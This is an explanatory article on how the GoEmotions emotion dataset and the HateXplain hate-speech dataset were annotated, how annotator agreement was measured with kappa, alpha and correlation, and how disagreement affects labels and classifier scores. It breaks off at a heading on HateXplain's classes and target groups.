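# GoEmotions and HateXplain: how two datasets for emotion and hate speech were annotated, and what was done with their annotators' disagreement

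## Subjective labels and how agreement is measured

GoEmotions and HateXplain are two collections of English social media posts that people labelled, the first for emotion and the second for hate speech. Both appeared in 2020. Researchers use such collections to train and test classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new text. Several people labelled each post and often disagreed, and both published datasets include every person's labels.

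Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), a team at Google, collected 58,009 English comments from Reddit for *GoEmotions*. Their annotators, whom the paper calls raters, chose from 27 emotions, such as admiration, annoyance, grief and joy, or marked a comment as Neutral. They could choose several emotions for one comment. Three people labelled each comment, and two more labelled it if no two of the first three had chosen the same emotion.

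Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur and Universität Hamburg, built *HateXplain* from 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network with little moderation. For each post, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled it hateful, offensive or normal. They also named the groups under attack and highlighted the words that justified the label.

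Labelling emotion and labelling hate speech are both subjective tasks. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call a task subjective when people hold different but valid beliefs about the correct labels, and hate speech is one of their main examples. Emotion is harder still in one respect, because the annotator has to infer a stranger's state of mind from a line or two of text. Štajner (2021), in *Exploring Reliability of Gold Labels for Emotion Detection in Twitter*, had six trained annotators choose one emotion, or neutral, for each of 210 tweets. A tweet about another evening and another cup of coffee drew three votes for neutral, two for sadness and one for joy, and the text doesn't show whether the writer enjoys such evenings. On average, any two annotators agreed on 50.4% of the tweets, yet when Štajner checked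 all the labels by hand, no annotator had made outright errors on more than 1% of them. Deciding what counted as an outright error was itself a judgement, and the sample is small, but carelessness is unlikely to explain so much disagreement.

Annotators also disagree for reasons other than subjectivity. Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini (2025), in *Is a bunch of words enough to detect disagreement in hateful content?*, cite a taxonomy of four reasons: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. In the four datasets of abusive language they studied, the share of items with a unanimous vote ranged from 42% to 86%. Those shares are hard to compare, because the number of annotators per item differed and five people are less likely to be unanimous than three.

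### From several votes to one label

A standard classifier trains on one right answer per post, so researchers have to combine the annotators' votes into a single label. They usually keep the majority label, the one that most annotators chose. Mathew and colleagues did this with their three votes per post, and had to leave out 919 posts on which each annotator had picked a different class. Demszky and colleagues used a looser rule to train their classifier, keeping any emotion that at least two annotators had chosen. On a comment with five annotators, two votes are therefore enough to keep an emotion, even though they are not a majority.

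Majority voting seems to help. Štajner compared labels from a single annotator with majority labels from three or five, and measured how well each kind matched the labels of the remaining annotators. The majority labels matched clearly better, but using five annotators improved little on using three. Part of the gain may come from leaving out difficult tweets. Štajner excluded tweets on which three annotators reached no majority, 17.0% on average, whereas a single annotator always supplies a label, even for the hardest cases.

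A majority label does not show how the annotators split. If two annotators call a post hateful and the third calls it offensive, the majority label is "hateful", just as it would be if all three had agreed. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each class. This post's soft label would be 0.67 hateful, 0.33 offensive and 0 normal, while a post that all three called hateful would get 1, 0 and 0. In GoEmotions, one annotator may choose several emotions for a comment, such as joy and excitement, so the shares can add up to more than 1. Anyone who wants a probability distribution then has to rescale them.

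Soft labels from three votes are crude. If 70% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful, three drawn at random will all say "hateful" about 34% of the time, which makes the post look uncontroversial, and a majority will say "not hateful" about 22% of the time. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) found that when annotators marked relations between medical terms in a sentence, the distribution of votes stabilized only at around 15 annotators per sentence. They expected this number to vary by field. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of work that keeps annotators' differing views, cites an earlier review with a similar conclusion, that learning from disagreement takes large datasets with many judgements per item from good annotators. GoEmotions and HateXplain are large enough, but they have only three to five votes per post.

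The choice of label also determines what counts as a good classifier. Most scores in this field compare a prediction with the majority label, so on the post with two votes for hateful and one for offensive, the answer "offensive" counts as wrong even though a third of the annotators gave it. The most common score is macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right, recall is the share of the true cases that it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If 10 of 100 comments have the label joy, a classifier that never predicts joy has an accuracy of 0.90, but its F1 is 0.95 for "not joy" and 0 for "joy", so its macro-F1 is 0.47. The first GoEmotions classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.46 over 28 classes, with F1 scores ranging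 from 0.86 for gratitude to 0 for grief.

### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of posts on which two annotators chose the same label. It flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes chance agreement out:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator used each label at their own overall rate but assigned labels to posts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

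Say that two annotators judge 100 posts for joy:

| | Second annotator: joy | Second annotator: not joy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: joy | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First annotator: not joy | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 5 + 85 of the 100 posts, so pₒ is 0.90. Each labels 10% of the posts "joy". By chance, both would use the label on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the posts and neither would on 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is much lower than pₒ because most of the agreement comes from the 85 posts that neither annotator labeled "joy". They agree on only five of the 15 posts that at least one of them gave that label.

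Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If the same two annotators had both said "joy" on 45 posts and both said "not joy" on 45, with the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. In GoEmotions, admiration is 30 times as frequent as grief, so a low kappa for a rare emotion and a high one for a common emotion may partly reflect their frequencies.

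Cohen's formula compares two sets of labels. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators and copes with missing votes. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, builds it from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For labels without an order, Dₒ is the share of disagreeing pairs among votes on the same post. A post with the votes hateful, hateful and offensive has three pairs, two of which disagree, so its share is 2/3. The average over posts weights each post by its number of votes, and a post with a single vote is excluded because it has no pairs. Dₑ is the expected share of disagreeing pairs when two votes are drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the joy example there are 200 votes, 20 for joy and 180 against. Dₒ is 0.10, Dₑ is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199), or 0.181, and alpha is 0.45. Alpha differs slightly from kappa because Dₑ is calculated without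 putting the first vote back before drawing the second.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the standard measure of agreement, and Mathew and colleagues report it for HateXplain. For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues preferred a correlation between annotators and give kappa for comparison. In the unordered form of alpha above, a split between hateful and normal counts as much as a split between hateful and offensive, though few people would regard the two as equally serious. Weighted versions can treat the split between hateful and normal as worse. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think weighted measures may suit many labelling tasks better, but concede that their values are even harder to interpret.

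All these coefficients are hard to interpret. Landis and Koch proposed a scale in 1977 that classes values between 0.41 and 0.60 as moderate agreement. Štajner's six annotators made hardly any outright errors, yet their average pairwise kappa was 0.41, at the bottom of that band. Artstein, in a chapter on agreement studies, also warns that a single figure for a whole dataset may mask differences between easy and hard items, between labels and between annotators. A kappa of 0.4 could therefore come from careful people who read the posts differently, or from a few careless people among many good ones.

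### Error or variation

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from low agreement. The older view is that each post has a correct label and a dissenting vote is most likely a mistake. If so, better instructions, better training and more voters should bring the labels closer to the truth, and the agreement figure is a fair measure of quality. This view has considerable merit, because some annotators click carelessly and some disagreements vanish once the instructions cover the case. A platform also needs a single decision on whether to remove a post, and users can reasonably ask it to decide similar posts the same way. Demszky and colleagues took this view when, to reduce noise, they removed emotion labels with only one vote from their training data.

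Aroyo and Welty argue against the assumption that each example has a single correct label. In their medical task, annotators all agreed that a sentence naming antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus expresses a treatment relation. They disagreed about a sentence saying that antibiotics were in short supply and DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer from this second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't say so directly. The split vote therefore carried information about the sentence that a majority label would have discarded. In their experience, more detailed guidelines removed disagreement but did not improve the labels, because annotators had to make choices they might not have thought valid.

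Plank (2022) gave this position its current name, human label variation, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. The term covers plausible differences between annotators' labels, whether they come from ambiguity, uncertainty, real disagreement or several answers being right. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two labels cannot both be right. Researchers who accept this position can train on soft labels or individual votes, and can score a classifier against the whole distribution of labels. The older practice persists, however. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research published between 2020 and 2025, describe a "consensus trap" in which researchers treat human disagreement as technical noise.

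The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Plank distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from variation, and accepts a majority vote where people largely agree, as on the capital of Italy. Aroyo and Welty still label annotators as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with nobody else in it. The camps still dispute how to treat a split vote whose cause is unknown. Keeping the split could train a classifier on a mistake, while discarding it could remove a reading that much of the public shares. When a post has only three votes, a two-to-one split looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires more votes, each annotator's record across many posts, or a person to reread the post. Plank lists separating errors from signal as an open problem.

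### What the annotators were asked to do

Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset makers should decide what they want from their annotators before annotation begins. Descriptive guidelines ask for the annotators' own views, so the resulting labels work like a survey of beliefs. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view in detail and ask annotators to apply it, whatever they personally think. Under descriptive guidelines, a split vote may reflect a real difference in views, though it may also come from a slip. Under prescriptive guidelines, it means that an annotator misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies the distinction to hate speech and recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation.

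To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators in Britain label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two annotators.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
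| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed written criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had a definition and an instruction to judge by criteria, but its members agreed no better than people who had been asked for their feelings. Annotators in both groups also tended to disagree about the same tweets. A short definition seems to leave annotators to fall back on their own views. The agreement scores are probably lower than a random sample would give, since all 200 tweets had already divided an earlier set of annotators. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one, so the experiment doesn't answer Aroyo and Welty's complaint about guidelines.

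HateXplain leans prescriptive in intent. Mathew and colleagues gave their workers a definition and examples of each class, and used a pilot task to select those who could classify posts accurately, which assumes that posts have correct labels. They took the three classes from an earlier Twitter dataset by Davidson and colleagues (2017), which also supplied the 200 tweets above. Röttger and colleagues judged that this earlier dataset did not clearly fit either kind of guideline, because its brief definition relies partly on annotators' impressions, such as what they think the writer intended. They did not rate HateXplain. Its workers had more guidance than Röttger and colleagues' control group, but definitions and examples were probably less effective than detailed criteria would have been for a distinction as fine as hateful versus offensive.

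GoEmotions is harder to classify. Demszky and colleagues asked annotators which emotions the writer of the comment expressed, whereas the descriptive prompt invited annotators to report their own feelings. But the GoEmotions guidance was thin, with only a definition of a line or less for each emotion and a few example texts. Annoyance, for instance, is defined as "mild anger, irritation", so each annotator has to decide where mild anger stops and anger begins. If one annotator chooses annoyance and two choose anger, they may have read the writer differently or only have different thresholds for calling something anger, and the definitions don't make it possible to tell which.

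## How GoEmotions was annotated and how far its annotators agreed

### Choosing the comments

Demszky and colleagues took comments from a public Reddit archive covering 2005, the site's first year, to January 2019. They used only subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, with at least 10,000 comments, and left out deleted comments and those not in English. Reddit's users lean young and male, and abusive language is common there, so the team filtered heavily. They removed subreddits that were not safe for work and had offensive or vulgar words in at least 10% of comments, then removed every remaining comment containing an offensive or adult word from their lists. They kept milder swearing because they thought it central to learning about negative emotions. They also read comments mentioning identity groups and removed any they judged offensive towards a particular ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation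 or disability. GoEmotions therefore probably contains much less hostility than Reddit as a whole.

The team selected comments that were 3 to 30 tokens long, where a token is a word or a punctuation mark. The median length was 12 tokens. To even out the lengths, the team capped the number of comments of each length at the number that had 12 tokens.

The team also wanted a reasonable balance of emotions, so they trained a classifier on about 2,200 comments from a pilot and used it to predict the emotions in the comments not yet labelled. They excluded any subreddit in which the classifier marked more than 30% of comments as neutral, or fewer than 20% as positive, as negative or as ambiguous, a category for emotions such as surprise that can be either positive or negative. This raised the average subreddit's share of negative comments from 19% to 27% and lowered its share of positive ones from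 41% to 35%. The team then capped the number of comments for each predicted emotion at the median across emotions, and the number from each subreddit at the median across subreddits. They drew the comments for annotation at random from the remaining 315,000, which came from 482 subreddits.

The balancing was less effective for individual emotions, and admiration remained far more frequent than grief. Capping the common emotions couldn't add examples of the rare ones. The pilot classifier probably also missed most of the grief, since even the team's final classifier, trained on about 20 times as many examples, found none of it in the test set.

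The team replaced people's names and religious terms in the released text with placeholders. The annotators saw the original wording, so they had slightly more information than a classifier trained on the released text.

### Settling the list of emotions

Paul Ekman's list of emotions, the best known in psychology, consists of joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise. Most earlier datasets used this list or something close to it, though only joy is clearly positive. Demszky and colleagues wanted a finer list that covered what people express on Reddit, without so many near-synonyms that annotators couldn't choose between them. They began with emotions that Alan Cowen, a co-author of GoEmotions, and Dacher Keltner had identified in 2017 from people's responses to short videos, and made sure their list included Ekman's six.

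The team then revised the list over two pilot rounds. Annotators labelled 3,000 comments in the first round and 2,000 new ones in the second, and could type in any emotion they found missing. The team dropped boredom, calmness, doubt, heartbroken and indifference, because annotators seldom chose them or agreed poorly on them. It added desire, disappointment, pride, realization, relief and remorse, which annotators had often suggested or the team had noticed in the comments. It also replaced some names with plainer ones, such as "ecstasy" with "excitement". In a 2021 post on Google's research blog, Demszky and colleagues said they had considered 56 categories.

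The final list has 12 positive emotions, 11 negative ones and four ambiguous ones (confusion, curiosity, realization and surprise), plus Neutral. All the published labels come from a third round, during which the list did not change. The team acknowledges that, because they had removed emotions partly for low agreement, the agreement figures are for a list already selected to be easier to agree on.

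### The annotation task

The 82 annotators were all native English speakers from India, and they cast an average of about 2,600 votes each. To defend this choice, the team cited a study by Cowen and others, in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. That study used recordings of speech, so it is weak evidence that the two groups would interpret slang, irony or American sports talk similarly in writing. The team also name the annotator pool as a possible source of bias.

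Annotators saw only the text of each comment, without its subreddit, author or preceding comment. They were asked to select every emotion they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. If they weren't certain of any, they were supposed to choose Neutral, so this label covers both comments without emotion, such as a dry statement of fact, and comments whose emotion the annotator couldn't make out, such as a remark that might be sarcastic.

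For particularly difficult comments, annotators could also tick a box, called "very unclear" in the data files, and choose no emotion. They ticked it in only 1.6% of votes, perhaps because Neutral was available for the same purpose. Su, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification*, counted 207,814 votes after removing these. Annotators could combine emotions, but 82.7% of the remaining votes had a single label and 15.0% had two.

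When the first three annotators had no label in common, two more had to vote. Demszky and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it can be estimated from the dataset's 211,225 votes on 58,009 comments. If every comment has either three or five votes, about 18,600 comments (32%) needed the extra annotators, and the first three shared a label on the other 68% or so.

### Two versions of the data

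The raw release has one row for each vote, with the annotator's ID number, so researchers can follow one person's choices across thousands of comments. It also gives the subreddit, the comment's author and the ID of the comment it replied to, none of which the annotators saw.

Most people who train classifiers use a smaller version, in which Demszky and colleagues applied their two-vote rule and dropped comments with no label left. If three annotators chose anger, annoyance and disappointment for a comment, and the two extra annotators chose annoyance and Neutral, the smaller version labels it only "annoyance". The file doesn't show that three of the five people chose something else.

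The smaller version has 54,263 comments, split into 43,410 for training, 5,426 for validation and 5,427 for testing. It leaves out the 3,746 comments on which no two annotators shared a label. The team said they published every vote because they expected these comments to include many difficult and ambiguous cases. The test set excludes them too, so published scores measure how well classifiers do on the easier 94% of the data.

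Requiring two votes also leaves fewer examples of the emotions that annotators rarely agree on. Among the 36,308 training comments with exactly one remaining label, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 12,823 labeled Neutral but only 88 labeled relief, 85 nervousness, 51 pride and 39 grief.

### Correlation and kappa

Demszky and colleagues' main measure of agreement is the interrater correlation, which they calculated separately for each emotion. For gratitude, for example, they took all the comments that one annotator had labelled and gave each a 1 if this annotator had chosen gratitude and a 0 if not. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between these numbers and the share of each comment's other annotators who had chosen gratitude (0, 0.5 or 1 when there are two others). The correlation is high if the annotator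 chose gratitude on the same comments as the others, and around 0 if the annotator labelled at random. The team repeated this for every annotator and averaged the results. They found correlations easier to interpret than kappa and better suited to a dataset in which the number of annotators per comment varies.

For comparison, the team also drew two votes at random from each comment and calculated Cohen's kappa for each emotion. The table gives both measures, the word most strongly associated with each emotion, and the F1 score of the team's own classifier. The number after each word is a z-score, which measures how much more typical the word is of comments with that emotion than of comments with other emotions. The team counted z-scores above 3 as highly significant.

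| Emotion | Kappa | Interrater correlation | Most typical word | Classifier F1 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.749 | 0.645 | thanks (75) | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.555 | 0.446 | love (76) | 0.78 |
| Amusement | 0.474 | 0.482 | lol (66) | 0.80 |
| Admiration | 0.468 | 0.535 | great (42) | 0.65 |
| Fear | 0.394 | 0.266 | scared (16) | 0.60 |
| Curiosity | 0.366 | 0.418 | curious (22) | 0.54 |
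| Remorse | 0.358 | 0.178 | sorry (39) | 0.66 |
| Sadness | 0.336 | 0.346 | sad (31) | 0.49 |
| Surprise | 0.331 | 0.275 | wow (23) | 0.50 |
| Anger | 0.307 | 0.207 | a swear word (24) | 0.47 |
| Joy | 0.301 | 0.296 | happy (32) | 0.51 |
| Optimism | 0.300 | 0.322 | hope (45) | 0.51 |
| Confusion | 0.270 | 0.217 | confused (18) | 0.37 |
| Caring | 0.252 | 0.237 | you (12) | 0.39 |
| Desire | 0.251 | 0.177 | wish (29) | 0.49 |
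| Disgust | 0.241 | 0.192 | disgusting (22) | 0.45 |
| Disapproval | 0.234 | 0.274 | not (16) | 0.39 |
| Excitement | 0.222 | 0.193 | excited (21) | 0.34 |
| Embarrassment | 0.218 | 0.177 | embarrassing (12) | 0.43 |
| Annoyance | 0.192 | 0.193 | annoying (14) | 0.34 |
| Approval | 0.187 | 0.385 | agree (24) | 0.36 |
| Relief | 0.185 | 0.172 | glad (5) | 0.15 |
| Disappointment | 0.184 | 0.186 | disappointing (11) | 0.28 |
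| Realization | 0.155 | 0.194 | realize (14) | 0.21 |
| Pride | 0.148 | 0.163 | proud (14) | 0.36 |
| Nervousness | 0.144 | 0.164 | nervous (8) | 0.35 |
| Grief | 0.095 | 0.162 | died (6) | 0.00 |

The simple mean of the 27 kappas is 0.29. Only gratitude, love, amusement and admiration exceed 0.40, and eight emotions are below 0.20. These figures are probably slightly too high, because comments received extra votes only when the first three annotators had no label in common. The extra votes could create matches on those comments but could not undo matches on others.

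Rarity explains only part of the difference in agreement between emotions. Fear, though fairly rare, has a kappa of 0.394, higher than the 0.192 for annoyance, which is common. The six emotions that the team added after the pilots closed gaps in the list but lowered average agreement. Their mean kappa is 0.21, against 0.32 for the other 21, and five of the six fall below the overall mean.

The two measures correlate at 0.85 across emotions, but they can rank a single emotion very differently. Approval ranks sixth of 27 by interrater correlation but 21st by kappa, while remorse ranks 21st by interrater correlation but seventh by kappa. This may be because interrater correlation counts every annotator equally, including any who labelled few comments, whereas kappa counts every comment equally. On both measures, gratitude, love, amusement and admiration are the top four, and grief, nervousness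 and pride are the bottom three.

### The 94% figure

In the 2021 post, Demszky and colleagues called agreement high because at least two annotators had chosen the same label on 94% of the comments. The figure is correct, but it is compatible with a mean kappa of 0.29 because agreement between two of up to five annotators is an easy standard to meet and, unlike kappa, the figure is not corrected for chance.

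A rough calculation shows how much chance contributes. Suppose that annotators ignored the text and drew one label each at random, with Neutral coming up 26% of the time, its actual share of all labels, and each of the 27 emotions equally often otherwise. Each emotion then has a probability of q = 0.74/27, or about 2.7%. The probability that five such labels are all different is

P(no match) = 27·26·25·24·23 · q⁵ + 5 · 0.26 · 27·26·25·24 · q⁴ ≈ 0.15 + 0.31 = 0.46

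The 0.15 is the probability of drawing five different emotions, and the 0.31 is the probability of drawing Neutral once and four different emotions. At least two of the five labels therefore match about 54% of the time. Two random labels match only 9% of the time, but five labels form ten pairs, and one matching pair is enough. At least two of the five labels would be Neutral on 39% of comments.

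Five draws are the right comparison even though most comments have only three votes. Under the team's procedure, a comment stopped at three votes only if it already had a match, and every other comment got five. The same assumptions give chance figures for two other standards:

| Standard | Random labels | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the first three annotators share a label | 23% | about 68% |
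| At least two annotators share a label, after extra votes | 54% | 94% |
| At least three annotators share a label, after extra votes | 5% | 31% |

54% is probably an underestimate of what random voting would produce. The calculation doesn't account for some emotions being more common than others, or for about one vote in six having more than one label, and both make matches more likely. It also leaves out the few votes without any label, which make matches slightly less likely.

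Annotators agreed far more often than chance would predict by every standard, so their votes depend on the text. The 31% figure is more informative than the 94% because chance explains so little of it, but it also means that no label had the support of three people on more than two-thirds of comments. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the individual votes to sort the comments by agreement. All annotators agreed on 13.6% of comments, some but not all agreed on 80.0%, and no two shared a label on 6.3%.

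### Are all 27 emotions separable?

Demszky and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that annotators reliably distinguish all 27 emotions. Their evidence comes from principal preserved component analysis (PPCA), which Cowen and others had used to study emotion in speech. PPCA finds combinations of variables that vary together across two sets of ratings of the same items, whereas the more familiar principal component analysis finds combinations that vary a lot within one dataset.

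For GoEmotions, the team removed votes for Neutral, kept the comments that still had at least three votes, and split the votes on each comment at random into two groups. Let X and Y be tables with a row for each comment and a column for each emotion, where X holds the average votes of one group and Y those of the other. The components are the eigenvectors of

XᵀY + YᵀX

A component is a weighted combination of emotions that could, for instance, contrast joy and admiration with anger and annoyance. If one group's votes put a comment on the joyful side, the other group's votes tend to do so too. The two groups' random mistakes aren't correlated, so the leading components reflect judgements that the groups share.

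The analysis always produces 27 components for 27 emotions, so the team tested how many were more than noise. They left out one annotator at a time and calculated the components from the other annotators' votes. For each component, they then correlated the left-out annotator's scores with the others' average scores, after removing whatever the earlier components had already explained. This gave each component 82 correlations, one per annotator, and the team used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether these tended to be above zero. All 27 components were significant, with p-values below 0.0000015 after correction for multiple tests. In Cowen's speech study, only 12 of 30 components were significant.

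This result is compatible with low kappas because the test checks whether annotators agree at all along a dimension, while kappa measures how much they agree. If all 82 annotators had a correlation of only 0.05 with the others, the p-value would still be tiny. Such weak patterns are easy to detect because, with 2,600 votes, chance alone moves a correlation by only about 0.02.

Suppose, for example, that annotators choose annoyance slightly more often than anger when a comment complains about a small inconvenience. Over thousands of comments this tendency would be clear, and merging the two labels would lose it. But two annotators could easily choose differently on any one comment. PPCA is therefore good evidence against merging the emotions, but weak evidence that the annotations are high-quality, which the paper claims PPCA demonstrates. Each annotator also belongs to the group with which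 the test compares the others, so the 82 correlations overlap and their p-values deserve little weight.

The team also found that annoyance correlated strongly with anger, joy with excitement, and nervousness with fear, and that the larger clusters corresponded closely to positive and negative sentiment. Demszky and colleagues took these clusters as a sign of quality and consistency, "despite no predefined notion of sentiment in our taxonomy". However, the annotators had picked their labels from a table that grouped the emotions by sentiment. The instructions told them to ignore the grouping where it didn't fit, but an annotator who hesitated between two labels, or clicked on the wrong one, was likely to end up with a nearby label of the same sentiment. The layout may therefore have made the clusters tidier, though joy and excitement are surely similar anyway.

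### Emotion words and classifier scores

Agreement is highest for emotions that writers signal with particular words. Grateful writers usually write "thanks", and amused ones write "lol" or "haha", but only two words, "died" and "rip", were significantly associated with grief, both weakly. Across the 27 emotions, an emotion's kappa correlates at about 0.88 with the score of its most typical word. This correlation is partly circular, because the team used the annotators' own labels to find the words, and such scores also tend to be higher for common emotions. Still, it fits the team's explanation that some emotions are less explicit in text and need more context to recognize, which annotators had little of because they saw each comment without its thread.

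Inoshita and colleagues found a related pattern using a different measure of how openly comments name an emotion. It combines how similar the emotion's name is to the comments labelled with it and what share of those comments contain a word from a standard emotion lexicon. Across emotions, this measure had a correlation of 0.51 with how well four language models' labels matched the human votes.

The classifier that Demszky and colleagues built in 2020 tended to do better on emotions that the annotators agreed on more. They trained BERT, Google's 2018 language model, further on the smaller version of the data to give a yes or no for each of the 28 labels. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.46, and its F1 across the 27 emotions correlates with kappa at about 0.90. Rarity lowers both F1 and kappa, so the correlation doesn't prove that disagreement caused the errors, but disagreement does leave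 fewer usable training examples and makes them less consistent. BERT tended to confuse rare emotions with more common ones of similar sentiment and intensity, such as grief with sadness and pride with admiration. Merging the emotions into Ekman's six plus Neutral raised macro-F1 to 0.64, and merging them into positive, negative, ambiguous and Neutral raised it to 0.69.

BERT also assigned more labels than the test set contained. Its average recall was 0.63 but its average precision was only 0.40, so on average 60% of the labels it assigned for an emotion counted as wrong. Some of those may have been labels that only one annotator chose and that the two-vote rule removed.

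Kappa gives a rough estimate of the F1 a human would score, because for a rare label, the F1 of one annotator's votes against another's is only slightly higher than their kappa. In the earlier example of two annotators judging posts for joy, kappa was 0.44 and F1 would be 0.50. With a mean kappa of 0.29, one annotator would reach a macro-F1 of around 0.3 against another, which suggests that a score near 1 was not a realistic target for a model. BERT's 0.46 doesn't show that it reads emotions better than people do, because two annotators had agreed on each of its test labels and comments without agreement had been removed.

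The labels were still useful for training despite the low agreement. Given only 100 or 200 training examples from another emotion dataset, classifiers first trained on GoEmotions did significantly better than classifiers that were not. This advantage largely disappeared when the classifiers trained on all of the other dataset's training examples.

Much of what classifiers learn from GoEmotions seems to come from single words. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021) trained logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on word counts that ignore word order. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.45, or 0.47 when they gave more weight to distinctive words. Both scores are about the same as the original BERT classifier's. Their own version of BERT reached 0.48.

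Scores on the 28 labels have risen slowly since then. Shvets (2025), in *Emo Pillars*, lists results of 0.49 from 2022, 0.51 from 2023 and 0.52 from 2024, and reached 0.55 himself. He used a language model, Mistral-7B, to invent 300,000 remarks by characters from the plots of films, books and television shows and to label them with the GoEmotions emotions. He then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, first on these remarks and then on GoEmotions. His score, averaged over three runs on the original test set, seems to be the best comparable one from 2025 and 2026. In two earlier studies he cites, GPT-4 scored only 0.13 and 0.22 without any training on the dataset.

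Small differences between such scores mean little, because the scores also depend on how high a label's probability must be before the classifier assigns it. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, an ordinary BERT classifier scored 0.31 when it assigned every label with a probability above 0.5, and 0.45 when each emotion had its own threshold. This 0.14 difference is larger than the entire gain from 2020 to 2025. The paper's improved model, EmotionBERT, scored 0.50 with separate thresholds.

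Higher scores usually come from an easier or different test. Su and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.65, but their test data included machine-labelled tweets and comments written by a language model. They also appear to have treated each vote as a separate example, in which case the same comment could be in both the training and test data. In *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) used the original test set with the seven Ekman-style classes. Their best score was 0.60, below the 0.64 reached in 2020. They tested 12 recent text encoders, models that turn a text into a list of numbers, and trained only a small classifier on top of each, whereas Demszky and colleagues had retrained all of BERT.

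## How HateXplain was annotated and how far its annotators agreed

### Finding the posts

A random sample of social media posts would contain little hate speech, so dataset makers usually search for it. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets, of which 73 used keywords to select posts and only four used Gab. For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues merged three existing word lists and used the combined list to find posts on Twitter and Gab.

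The three lists came from different kinds of search. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) started from terms that internet users had reported to the website Hatebase as hate speech. Some of these, such as "bird" and "charlie", are nearly always harmless. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues, 2019) searched for slurs and demeaning phrases, and later for topics that attract abuse, such as feminism and illegal immigration. The third list came from an earlier study of Gab by some of the HateXplain team, *Spread of hate speech in online social media* (Mathew, Dutt and colleagues, 2018). They chose 45 terms that were unambiguous on Gab and left out words with innocent uses, such as "banana".

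The share of posts found to contain hate words depends heavily on the list used. The 45 terms appeared in 0.79% of the 21 million Gab posts that Mathew, Dutt and colleagues collected. *What is Gab?* (2018) covers much of the same period but reports hate words in 5.4% of 22 million posts.

A word list also misses hatred that uses none of its words. Wang and colleagues give the example of antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often rely on coded language instead of slurs. HateXplain's vocabulary is correspondingly narrow. At least one of three words, referring to Black people, Jews and Muslims, appears in 30% of the hateful posts. In the offensive posts, 47% contain at least one of another three: an insult about disability, a sexist insult and the word "white".

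The tweets date from January 2019 to June 2020 and come from a random 1% of all tweets. The Gab posts come from the 2018 study, which covered October 2016 to June 2018. The team removed reposts and duplicates. They also excluded posts with links, pictures or videos, since the annotators might not have been able to see what these showed. They kept emojis and replaced usernames with a placeholder. The average HateXplain post has 23 tokens and the median GoEmotions comment has 12, so HateXplain's annotators usually had more text to judge from.

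The paper doesn't explain how the team chose 20,148 posts from all those that matched the lists. Readers therefore can't use the share of hateful posts in HateXplain to estimate how common hate speech is on either platform.

### The three classes and the target groups

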